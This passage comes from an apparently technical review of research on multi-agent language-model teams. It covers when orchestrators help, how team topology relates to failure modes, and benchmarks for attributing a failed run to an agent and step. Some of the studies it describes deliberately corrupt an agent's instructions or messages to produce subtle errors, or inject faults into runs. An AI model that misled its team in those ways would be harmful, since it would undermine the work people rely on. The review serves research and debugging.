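| **Numerical drift** | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| **Coordination failure** | – | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

Orchestrators did best on omissions, perhaps because an agent that reads three reports can see that one lacks something the others mention. Numerical drift covers accumulated rounding errors and mistakes in converting units, which a reviewer may find only by redoing the calculation. The billing team's confusion of cents and dollars is an example. Hybrid teams did worst on numerical drift, at 26.4%, and also had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases.

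### From the preprint to the published article

Kim and colleagues' 2026 journal article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* makes more cautious claims and adds two benchmarks, bringing the total to 260 configurations. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real software bugs, and in Terminal-Bench, they work on a command line.

Both versions fit a statistical model that predicts a configuration's success from the language model's ability, the task and how the agents coordinate. On held-out configurations, the preprint's model explained 51.3% of the variation in success. With six benchmarks, the figure fell to 37.3%, or 41.3% with a measure of ability drawn from the agents' own tasks. The preprint also reported an R² of 0.89 for predicting results in an unseen domain, but the revision describes predicting absolute success rates across domains as a challenge. Both versions report that the statistical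 model picks the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations within the domains it was fitted on.

The evidence that error amplification lowers success also weakened. In the preprint, amplification did more harm on tasks with many tools (coefficient −0.097), but in the revision the coefficient is 0.022 and could easily be due to chance. The revision still shows amplification doing more harm where single agents already do well. That effect is significant when the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.030), but it isn't among the three effects that survive a correction for testing 19 at once.

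The researchers gave each architecture one amplification value and used it for every benchmark, so the analysis has only five distinct values. It can hardly separate the effect of amplification from the effects of everything else that differs between the architectures, and more data of the same sort would not solve this problem.

### Do stronger models need an orchestrator?

The article's best-supported finding is that teams are unlikely to help once a single agent does a task well enough, which Kim and colleagues put at a success rate of about 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, adding an orchestrator and workers raised GPT-5 nano's success rate from 5% to 35% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 75% to 70%. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

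Each of these success rates comes from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If a single agent scored well partly by luck, any team would look worse by comparison, so some of the 94% may reflect chance. But Lyu and colleagues' results on difficult coding tasks, where the team's advantage shrank with a newer model, fit the same pattern.

Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models on web research.

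| Model | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 45% | 48% | 48% | 39% | 35% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 36% | 44% | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 34% | 48% | 40% | 40% | 36% |

The statistical model predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three, but they did not do best with any of them, so its 87% accuracy cannot be assumed for new models. Independent teams did slightly better than single agents on both Gemini models, so working without review is less reliably harmful than one would expect from the factor of 17.2.

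Strong models may still gain from teams on tasks they mostly fail, because the threshold depends on how hard the task is for the model. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found large gains of this kind in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems where Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved under 10% of the tasks, a team of communicating agents did as well as four times as many agents working separately. In another test, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four working alone.

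These teams had no orchestrator or assigned roles, and the agents communicated through a shared folder. They had clear feedback on their progress, such as the size and accuracy of the program, so they could recognise a better solution without a supervisor. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better where there is no clear measure of progress or too little computation.

### Weak orchestrators and weak workers

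If an orchestrator's mistakes do the most damage, using a weak model as the orchestrator should reduce performance more than using weak models as workers. Kim and colleagues tested both on the web research tasks.

| Stronger and weaker model | Strong model throughout | Weak workers only | Weak orchestrator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano** | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7** | 43% | 37% | 42% |
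| **Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash** | 37% | 18% | 23% |

Weak workers lowered scores slightly more than a weak orchestrator in all three model families, by 2 to 5 points, but weakening the workers meant replacing three agents instead of one. Per agent, the orchestrator mattered more in the OpenAI and Google teams, where replacing it alone lowered scores by 13 or 14 points. The Claude results are harder to interpret because the preprint elsewhere reports a score of 32% for the all-strong Claude team, which would mean that the weak orchestrator improved performance.

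Using a weaker model as the orchestrator is also an imperfect way to test what happens when workers receive mistaken instructions, because a weak orchestrator may still pass on the question correctly and leave the difficult research to its workers.

### A faulty worker under a sound supervisor

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) provide earlier support for hierarchy in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems and measured how much performance fell. They did this either by rewriting the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle errors or by intercepting its messages and corrupting about a fifth of the lines or sentences. The tasks were writing code, solving arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translating sentences and judging which of two answers was better.

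| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchical** | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater or a solver | 5.5% |
| **Flat** | Camel, SPP | An assistant or a programmer | 10.5% |
| **Linear** | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The agent that writes the code | 23.7% |

The order was the same for both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for both kinds of fault. But the researchers never made the agent at the top of a hierarchy faulty. In MAD, where a judge hears two debaters, the fault was always in a debater. The experiment therefore shows that a sound supervisor can recover from a faulty worker, but it doesn't test what happens when the supervisor is wrong.

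Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the supervisor seeing several answers to the same question. An orchestrator that gives each worker a different part of the job, as in the billing example, has only one version of the schema and nothing to compare it with. The linear systems also lacked a second version, which may explain their large losses better than their linear structure does. The mix of tasks may also have favoured the hierarchical systems. Coding was by far the most sensitive to faults, and one linear and one flat system did only coding, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks.

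Review could also restore performance in systems without a hierarchy. The researchers told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector to correct messages between agents. In the most vulnerable linear and flat systems, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

Later studies also found that faulty workers do limited damage in a centralized team, but they did not find that such teams are safer in general. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, errors spread much further from the hub than from a worker. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, hierarchical teams never recovered from losing the final evidence. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues likewise found in *Language model teams as distributed systems* (2026) that centralized and decentralized teams are vulnerable in different ways, as distributed computing theory predicts.

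### When the supervisor is a bottleneck

A supervisor can cause failures without making a factual mistake if the workers depend on it for information. *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns* (Agha and Miqdad, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, compared three architectures for agents that write unit tests. Each architecture ran 30 tasks three times on Claude Sonnet 4, which is well behind current models.

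| Architecture | Success rate | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| **Sequential** | 92.2% | $0.089 |
| **Single agent** | 81.1% | $0.083 |
| **Hierarchical** | 54.4% | $0.308 |

The hierarchical system cost more than three times as much as the sequential one and failed far more often. Agha and Miqdad read a sample of the traces and found what they call a "supervisor information bottleneck" in every failing hierarchical task. A unit test has to match the exact names, inputs and outputs of the code it checks, and a supervisor's paraphrase can easily omit one of them.

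The paper cautions that its experiments used one model and one benchmark, and that the prompts were not tuned for each architecture, so a hierarchy with better prompts might have done much better. Even so, sequential teams outperformed teams with a central coordinator in both this study and Dochkina's, on work where later steps depended on earlier ones.

*OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* used a simulated Mars rover to compare a single agent that saw the whole scenario with an orchestrated team of specialists in telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The single agent was slightly more accurate, though chance could explain the difference, and it was much faster and used far fewer tokens. Judging whether a route is safe requires considering the terrain and the rover's condition together, so dividing the evidence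 among specialists created extra work.

### Holding information constant

Most of these comparisons change both the architecture and the information available to agents. An orchestrator that reads three workers' reports has seen more than a single agent, and a worker that reads only a brief has seen less. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) stress this problem in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, and credit earlier work by Ao and colleagues with identifying it. If two teams differ in their tools, retrieved documents or transcript length, a difference in their results can't be attributed to coordination.

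Their own experiment compared five ways of coordinating agents on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all resolved after the model's training data ended. Every configuration had the same tools and prompt template, the same length limit on each reply, and no web search. Total computation could still vary with the architecture, so the experiment controlled it less tightly than outside information.

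The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). It splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Two teams can have the same total score but fail differently, one by being overconfident and the other by giving every question nearly the same probability.

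Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted the pattern of reliability and resolution for each configuration, and three of the five predictions were right. No difference between any two configurations remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With only 100 questions, the study could have missed moderate differences, but it does not support the idea that one way of coordinating is clearly better when all the agents have the same information. A forecast also has no separately built parts that must fit together, so the result is weak evidence about jobs like the billing one.

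### Faults, reviews and tasks

Much of the disagreement comes from which agents the researchers corrupted. Huang and colleagues corrupted workers and left supervisors sound, which is the best case for a central orchestrator, while Xie and colleagues also corrupted the hub, the worst case. To know which case applies, a builder needs the orchestrator's own error rate, but none of these experiments measured how often an ordinary orchestrator writes a wrong brief.

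The quality of the review explains much of the remaining difference. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the supervisor could compare competing answers, while the Chalmers supervisor separated the workers from information they needed. Reviewers can have access to the original material without a hub, and the best source of information may depend on the fault. Meiklejohn reports that in the MAS-FIRE experiments, teams with a shared message pool had a 25% advantage in coping with agents that lost their memory. Such agents can reread the pool instead of relying on an orchestrator to repeat what they forgot.

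Finally, an orchestrator suits tasks that divide into separate questions, such as those in Finance Agent, better than tasks in which every step changes the next. It may also help where agents would otherwise compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader with clearly stated priorities improved results. In a group food order, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages was a better remedy. One agent serving all the users still did better than separate agents in all four of the study's environments.

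## Whether topology predicts the type of failure

If each topology had its own typical failures, knowing a failed run's topology would make it easier to find what went wrong. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu et al.) tests this idea most directly, by comparing the topologies of 851 MAST traces with the failure modes recorded in them.

### Typical failures of each topology

If topology made no difference, each failure mode would make up about the same share of failures in every topology. The researchers compared the counts they would then expect with the actual ones, using a chi-squared test:

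χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The result was 409.9, far higher than chance would produce. The table lists the failures that were more common than expected and the researchers' explanation for each. The 851 traces include no decentralized teams, so the table's row for them comes from two other collections, in which the researchers inserted most of the faults.

| Topology | Typical failure | Explanation |
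|---|---|---|
| **Layered** | Information loss: agents withhold information or ignore what they receive | Messages only travel forward, so a fact lost early never reaches the later stages |
| **Centralized** | Misaligned verification: runs stop too early, or agents check results too little or wrongly | The hub's standard for the whole job gradually stops matching what the workers are doing |
| **Decentralized** | Role confusion | Peers share responsibility for coordination, so they wait for each other or lose track of who does what |
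| **Shared message pool** | Drifting interpretation | The pool fills with messages whose scope is unclear, and later readers silently reinterpret what earlier agents meant |

A failure can be typical in this sense but rare. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 3% of the failures in MAST, so a layered team could have far more of both than other teams and still fail mostly in other ways.

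The explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them, and two of them may describe the wrong failures. Liu and colleagues list role confusion under MAST's code 2.1, which means a conversation reset. Breaking a role is code 1.2. They also describe codes 2.2 and 2.3, which they found in shared message pools, as specification violations and inconsistency. In MAST, these codes mean failing to ask for clarification and drifting from the task. Ambiguous messages in a pool could explain why agents misread earlier intentions, but they don't obviously explain why agents fail to ask questions.

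### How MAScope diagnoses a trace

Liu and colleagues used the pattern to build a diagnostic tool called MAScope. Its first stage infers the topology from the trace, because many logs don't record it. Software replaces the agents' names with placeholders and selects about 4,000 tokens of text that are likely to show which agents work together. A language model then lists up to 24 relations, such as one agent directing another or reading from a shared store, and cites the passage that supports each. Fixed rules reject relations that don't match their cited passages. The model proposes a topology from the remaining relations, and another set of rules decides the final label, giving priority to evidence of a shared store.

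In the second stage, a judge model reads the trace and decides which of the 14 failure modes it contains. The judge also receives the topology label, a short description of how such teams tend to fail, and the rate of each failure mode in that topology:

π_τ(c) = N_τ,c / N_τ

N_τ is the number of traces with topology τ, and N_τ,c is the number of those with failure mode c. The researchers calculated these rates from 400 traces in an earlier data release, none of which were among the 851. They told the judge to check each failure mode against the trace instead of relying on the rates alone.

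They scored the judge by macro-F1. The F1 score for one failure mode combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 12 traces contain a failure and the judge flags 10 traces, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 score is about 0.55. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all 14 failure modes, so a rare failure counts as much as a common one. Because several failure modes appear in fewer than 20 of the 851 traces, a few of the judge's answers can noticeably change the average.

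| Judge | Traces | Without topology context | With topology context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-mini (small)** | 851 MAST traces | 0.173 | 0.350 | 0.177 |
| **GPT-5.4 (stronger)** | 851 MAST traces | 0.372 | 0.399 | 0.027 |
| **gpt-mini (small)** | Injected faults | 0.304 | 0.321 | 0.017 |
| **GPT-5.4 (stronger)** | Injected faults | 0.320 | 0.356 | 0.036 |

On the MAST traces, the judges in the table received the correct topology. When MAScope had to infer the topology instead, the small judge scored 0.346, almost as high as when it was given the correct one. MAScope identified the topology correctly in 93.8% of these traces.

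### Why the small judge improved

Liu and colleagues argue that the small judge gained more because it is worse at working out a team's structure from the trace. If so, the small judge should also have gained more on the injected faults, but the stronger judge gained about twice as much as the small one on those.

Another possibility is that the small judge was poorly calibrated to how often each failure mode occurs. The failure rates would correct this on the MAST traces, where failures probably occur at rates similar to those in the earlier release. They would help less with injected faults, whose frequencies depend on what the experimenters inserted. If so, much of the gain on the MAST traces comes from the usual failure rates and only part from the topology.

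The published scores don't show which of these explanations is right. The researchers defined versions of the judge that received only the topology label, only the failure rates, or both without the description, but they report scores only for the judge with no context and the judge with full context. They also didn't test a judge that received failure rates averaged across all topologies. If that judge did nearly as well as the one with full context, knowing the topology would add little.

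The labels are another limitation, because a language model produced most of MAST's annotations. A higher score therefore mainly means closer agreement with that model. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that different judge models can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same inputs and definitions.

### One framework for each topology

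The main problem with the 851 traces is that each topology comes from a single framework, so the effects of topology can't be separated from the effects of framework. All 256 layered traces come from ChatDev, all 165 centralized traces from Magentic-One, and all 430 shared-pool traces from MetaGPT.

These frameworks also differ in their prompts, roles, review steps, stopping rules and tasks. In the data that Cemri and colleagues collected, ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote software, while Magentic-One answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Magentic-One's verification failures could come from the difficulty of checking an answer found on the web, and a layered team might have had the same trouble.

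Differences in implementation can be mistaken for effects of architecture. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compared nine frameworks on the same model and found that the choice of orchestration could increase delay by a factor of more than 60. A minimal program with the same kind of orchestration avoided that delay, so it came from the slow framework's implementation.

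ChatDev and MetaGPT can be compared on the same programming tasks. Cemri and colleagues found that MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many in verification. This is hard to reconcile with drifting interpretation as the typical failure of a shared pool, because all three codes grouped under drifting interpretation belong to inter-agent misalignment. The two analyses used different sets of traces, so both could be accurate, but their disagreement is a reason not to treat the pattern as settled, even for these two frameworks. MetaGPT's classification as a shared pool is also disputed, and reclassifying it as layered would move half the traces.

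The paper reports 39 degrees of freedom for its chi-squared test, which would be right for four topologies and 14 failure modes, (4 − 1) × (14 − 1). With three topologies, the number should be 26. The reported p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ matches 26, so the 39 is probably a slip in the text, and the association remains.

The test also assumes independent counts, but one trace can contain several failure modes that tend to occur together. Suppose, as an extreme case, that failures always came in threes, so every trace counted three times. Dividing 409.9 by three gives about 137, which is still far too large to be chance. So something about the three groups of traces affects which failures occur. But a claim about topologies in general rests on three frameworks, and adding thousands of traces from the same three would not strengthen it.

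Some of the association could also follow from the definitions. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, repeating a step, resetting a conversation and losing the conversation history are failure modes that presuppose a shared process. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, warns that several kinds of inter-agent misalignment can't occur without communication. Agents that never exchange messages can't ignore each other's messages, so finding fewer such failures in their team isn't evidence of how well it works.

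### Predicting failures in an unseen framework

A prediction that depends on topology should carry over to another framework with the same topology. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on descriptions of each team's communication graph and simple features of the trace, such as its length and certain keywords. Its macro-F1 was 0.490 when the training data included all three frameworks. When they trained it on two frameworks and tested it on the third, the score fell to 0.226. The score of a classifier that used the text of the trace fell from 0.296 to 0.127.

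The fall in the classifier's score doesn't show whether failures depend on the framework or on the topology. Leaving out Magentic-One also leaves out every centralized team, so the classifier had no way to learn how such teams fail, and its score should fall in either case. The fall would be strong evidence against topology if the classifier had trained on other frameworks with the same topology as the unseen one. The researchers acknowledge that framework and topology changed at once.

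Liu and colleagues also report that their method keeps 82% of its score across frameworks. However, the judge in that comparison used failure rates from the full set of traces, including those from the framework that was supposed to be unseen, so they leave this result out of their strict conclusion about unseen frameworks.

### The collection built within one framework

The researchers' best reply to the objection about frameworks is a set of 408 traces, 102 for each of the four topologies, that they produced with a single program written with the LangGraph library. The log format and the agents' identifiers stay the same across topologies, while the links between agents and the pattern of repeated steps change. Any difference in failures between these topologies therefore couldn't come from the framework.

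This is close to the right design, but the paper uses the collection mainly to test whether MAScope can recognise a topology without clues from the framework. MAScope did so in 76.5% of traces, but in only 56.9% of those with a shared message pool. Recognising a topology doesn't show that it causes particular failures. On that question, the paper reports only that the pattern was "qualitatively consistent" across the collections, and doesn't give the failure counts for this one.

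The researchers also inserted a fault into most of these runs. They divided the runs almost evenly among seven kinds of fault and a normal condition, which leaves about 13 normal runs per topology. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, it would appear in one or two of those 13.

The third collection has 961 traces, all with injected faults, from layered, centralized and decentralized teams. Each type of fault had a MAST code assigned in advance, so the frequency of each failure depends partly on which faults the researchers chose. They kept only the runs in which the fault did enough damage. Comparing how often the same fault passed that filter in each topology could show which teams are more vulnerable to it, but the paper doesn't report how many runs the filter removed from each topology.

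Liu and colleagues can also reply that a diagnostic tool can work without identifying the cause. If ChatDev often loses information, a judge given that fact can diagnose ChatDev better, whether the links or the prompts are responsible. This is a good defence of MAScope for frameworks already in its data, but a builder who wants to prevent failures by changing the topology has to know whether the links cause them.

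### Failures that depend on structure

Other studies provide stronger evidence for one part of the pattern, the loss of information. In *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a unique identifier and measured how far it travelled through the team. Topology explained 7% to 40% of the variation, depending on the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, the identifier got almost all the way through teams with direct links, an average of 78% of the way through branching trees, and 50% through graphs where several branches met at one agent.

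The researchers traced much of the loss to agents where branches meet, which tend to omit details that appear in only one of their inputs. A handoff in these graphs lost the identifier 1.6 to 5 times as often as a handoff in a simple chain. The result supports the idea that information disappears when agents have to forward it, but indicates that the risk is greatest when agents merge several reports, which orchestrators do constantly.

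Topology affected the other failures in the study less consistently. It was clearly associated with the spread of false beliefs in only one of the four models, all of which were small or inexpensive. The researchers also wrote each task for one topology, because moving a task to an unsuitable team would create failures of its own. They compared tasks from the same field with the same complexity, but differences between topologies may still partly be differences between tasks.

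Topology can almost completely determine whether some failures occur. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) looked for faults that occur when agents change the same data at the same time. Of 16 common team designs, six let several agents write to one shared place within a single step. In 20 runs of each design, the fault appeared every time in these six and never in the other ten, with all three model families. The test forced the agents in the six vulnerable designs to act simultaneously, so the results show that the fault can occur, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

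The six vulnerable designs included hierarchical teams, swarms and shared message stores, so a label such as "centralized" would not have identified them. Vulnerability depended on whether two agents could write to the same place at once. Similarly, Mazumder and colleagues' result depended on whether branches met at one agent. Specific features like these may predict failures better than the four broad topologies do.

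A single number calculated from the communication graph has had mixed success. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, start from a matrix P that describes how agents pass information to each other and calculate

M = (I − γP)⁻¹

which adds up routes of every length through the team, with γ giving less weight to longer ones. They used three properties of M to rank topologies by three kinds of failure. One ranked resistance to disruption perfectly, another partly predicted how teams reach consensus, and the third ranked the build-up of errors in exactly the wrong order. Perfect rankings are weak evidence when there are only a few topologies to rank. With three, a random ranking is right one time in six.

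### Comparisons with natural failures

A fair test would leave agents to make their own mistakes. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten web applications and ten ways of organising the same kind of team. For each application and model, it kept the requirements, the number of rounds and the scoring the same. Changing how the team was organised could change the score by more than 30 points out of 100.

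The best arrangement also depended on the model. For a messaging application, a team with a project manager scored 94 with Claude Opus 4.8, the second-best result for that model. With GPT-5.5, the same arrangement scored 86, the lowest of the ten arrangements. Each combination ran only once, so chance may explain some of the difference. The arrangements also differed in who owned which part, when agents worked and who could reject a result, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the links between agents. Its scores measure how much of the application worked, not whether different arrangements failed in different ways.

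*Silo-Bench* found a similar dependence on the model when teams worked on the same problems but communicated in different ways. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 40% of cases when agents broadcast their messages and 32% when they shared files. GPT-OSS-120B did better with direct messages (20%) than with broadcasts (14%). If the same change helps one model and harms another, a table of typical failures by topology would need a separate version for each model.

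Nechepurenko and Shuvalov came closest to the ideal design in their forecasting experiment, which controlled the agents' information and let errors occur naturally. The next table compares the predictions they wrote down in advance with the results. Calibration error, the Brier score's reliability term, should be low, and resolution should be high.

| Team | Prediction | Calibration error | Resolution |
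|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent agents, averaged** | Moderate error, high resolution | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| **Debate** | Error and resolution both fall over the rounds | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| **Orchestrator with specialists** | Low error, moderate resolution | 0.025 | 0.112 |
| **Sequential stages** | Both depend on the first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| **Agents that must agree** | Very low error around the agreed value, very low resolution | 0.026 | 0.094 |

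The orchestrator was supposed to improve calibration by reviewing the specialists' answers, but its team had one of the highest calibration errors. The researchers count three predictions as upheld, including the one for agents that must agree. Counting that one is generous, because although the team had the lowest resolution, it also had the highest calibration error. The prediction for sequential stages was hard to disprove, since both a good first stage and a bad one would fit it.

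Two kinds of forecasting error are also much less specific than MAST's 14 failure modes. Kim and colleagues counted more specific errors and designed their comparison to keep prompts, tools and computing budgets the same, but their architectures differed in rounds of review and debate as well as in how agents were linked. Zhou and colleagues held the task, model and injected fault constant and found that topology barely changed the share of runs that failed silently (17.6% in the sequential workflow and 16.6% in the flat one). The flat workflow failed less often overall, so in their tests topology had more effect on whether a team recovered than on whether its failures were visible.

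### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would change only the links between agents. One program would run every task in every topology, so that a difficult task could not make one topology look worse. The models, prompts, tools, agent roles and starting information would stay the same, and the experimenters would not insert faults.

The researchers would also need to state in advance which failures they expect from each topology, and exclude failure modes that some topologies make impossible. Where possible, they would use automatic checks to label failures, such as testing whether a particular fact reached the agent that needed it, because a human or model reading the trace can usually see the topology and may be biased toward the failures expected from it.

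Comparing topologies requires many repeated runs. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) measured how much results vary between configurations that should perform equally well. Across two sets of runs on 100 customer-service tasks, the gaps ranged from −3 to +18 percentage points, and no difference that looked significant in the first set remained so in the second. Rare failures require even more runs. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs in one topology and 10% in another, detecting the difference reliably takes about 435 runs of each topology, or roughly 1,700 runs for four topologies. The LangGraph collection has about 13 normal runs per topology.

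Repeating the experiment in a second framework would show how much of the pattern is due to the first. If layered teams lost more information in both frameworks, topology would be the likely cause. If the typical failures changed with the framework, the pattern in the 851 traces would mostly be specific to ChatDev, Magentic-One and MetaGPT.

This experiment would still test only topology, while the mirroring hypothesis is about how well topology fits the task. A chain suits a job in which each part depends only on the one before, but it leaves two dependencies in the billing job without a direct link. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* gives a reason to take fit seriously, because it reports that coordination success fell from above 90% to below 30% when the communication structure was mismatched. The experiment should therefore include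 tasks with different dependencies. If mirroring holds for agents, the same chain should fail in different places on different tasks, and the dependencies without direct links should predict those places better than the label "layered" does.

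## How to audit an agent pipeline by its structure

Builders have to look for faults in their pipelines without waiting for that experiment. They can read the trace of a failed run to work out what went wrong, or examine the job and the team before a run to look for places where it could fail. Researchers have built several benchmarks for failure attribution, the task of identifying which agent and which step caused a run to fail.

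### Finding the cause in a trace

The first such benchmark was Who&When (2025), a set of 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. A language model then had to identify both from the log, by reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly judging which half contained the error. The best results reported in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) were slightly over 50% for naming the agent but only about 13% for naming the step.

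*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model attributing a failure to the wrong step. A team of agents had to find a figure in a university paper about feeding a dragon. At step 3, an agent searched the web with an inaccurate description and got the wrong results, which misled the agents that followed. The model attributed the failure to a later step, in which an agent tried to read a file, probably because that step's log contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

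Ge and colleagues' own method, FAMAS, runs the failed task again several times and looks for actions that go with failure. It adapts a technique from software testing called spectrum-based fault localization. One standard formula scores how suspicious an action is:

S = f / √((f + u)(f + s))

Here f is the number of failed runs that contain the action, u is the number of failed runs that don't, and s is the number of successful runs that do. Suppose five runs fail and five succeed. An action that occurs in four of the failures and one of the successes scores 4/√(5 × 5), or 0.80. An action that occurs in all ten runs scores 5/√(5 × 10), or 0.71. FAMAS also adjusts for how active each agent is, so that it doesn't miss agents that rarely act.

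FAMAS found the right step in 29.35% of the Who&When runs. How much this improves on the earlier best method is unclear. Ge and colleagues describe it as 49% better, which implies that the earlier method's accuracy was about 20%, but elsewhere they report that accuracy as under 10%. FAMAS also needs runs that differ from each other. If the schema worker in the billing job guessed the same wrong rounding rule every time and every run failed, the guess would get the top score of 1, but so would every other action that occurred in all the runs.

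*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each step against rules, which it writes from the descriptions of the agents' tools, any policies the agents must follow, and what has happened in the run so far. In one case, a shopping agent reported that 11 T-shirt options were available, and AgentRx counted the options in the retrieved data to check whether the number matched. A language model then reads the run and a list of the broken rules, and identifies the first failure from which the run never recovered.

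Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs from four sources. The table shows how often GPT-5 identified the right step with and without the tool.

| Source of the runs | Median steps | Model alone | Best result with AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flash (diagnosing cloud outages)** | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| **Sample from MAST and Who&When** | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| **Magentic-One (web and file tasks)** | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
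| **τ-bench (customer service for a shop)** | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

The last column overstates what an auditor would gain, because it shows the best of several configurations for each source, and the best one varied. For Flash, the best configuration used a checklist of failure types and no list of broken rules. The length of the run mattered more than the tool.

AgentRx can also flag a symptom instead of the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned the rest of the work as if it had downloaded a PDF, which it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a content filter that blocked the team at step 51, rather than to this earlier error.

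### Why the step is harder to name than the agent

The responsible agent is easier to identify than the faulty step, partly because a run has fewer agents than steps. In a run with five agents and 30 steps, a random guess names the right agent 20% of the time and the right step about 3% of the time. An auditor can also infer a lot about the responsible agent from its role, but identifying the step requires knowing what the agent had seen at that moment.

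Defining the decisive step is difficult too. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, defines it as the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t* = min {t : every feasible continuation after step t fails}

Taken literally, this would often put the decisive step near the end of the run, because an agent could almost always notice an earlier mistake and correct it. The annotators therefore also considered whose job it was to correct it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier that should have caught it does not, the decisive step is the verifier's. This seems reasonable, but it makes the choice of decisive step depend on how the builder assigned responsibilities as well as on what happened.

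TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from three systems. With the full trace, the main method correctly identified the agent at fault 65.9% of the time and the step at fault 30.3% of the time. When it could also rerun the system from a suspected step to test what would have happened otherwise, these figures rose only to 66.7% and 33.3%. Before discussing their answers, the experts who annotated the runs also agreed less about steps than about agents (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

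Early mistakes were harder to find than late ones in Magentic-One. The method found the decisive step 8% of the time when it was in the first third of the run, compared with 52% when it was in the last third. Dividing the job badly is one such early mistake, since its effects may not appear until agents try to use each other's work.

### Scores on injected errors

Annotating failures by hand is slow. Barke and colleagues' 170 runs took 62.5 hours to annotate. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this work by creating failures. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), a paper on training models for failure attribution, the benchmark keeps only the errors that turned a success into a failure, so the step that caused each failure is known. It has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks.

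However, an injected error may be recognisable without any understanding of the run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that processed the words in each step separately, so it could not compare steps. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95.2% of the runs from another system, smolagents. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in only 56% to 59% of the ALFAgent runs.

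In ALFAgent's runs, the agent's written reasoning also almost always stopped at the injected error, which gave the error away. Xu and Gao trained models on these runs, and the models scored 99.7% to 100%. When the researchers filled in the missing reasoning, those scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

An auditor has to deal with natural failures, and a tool that does well on injected ones can be of little use in practice. In a separate benchmark that contains both, a classifier that saw only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the injected errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones.

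Training can still help. *AgenTracer*, a small model trained on replayed runs and injected faults, outperformed much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Who&When contains natural failures, so this lead can't come merely from detecting traces of an injection.

### Failures with no single culprit

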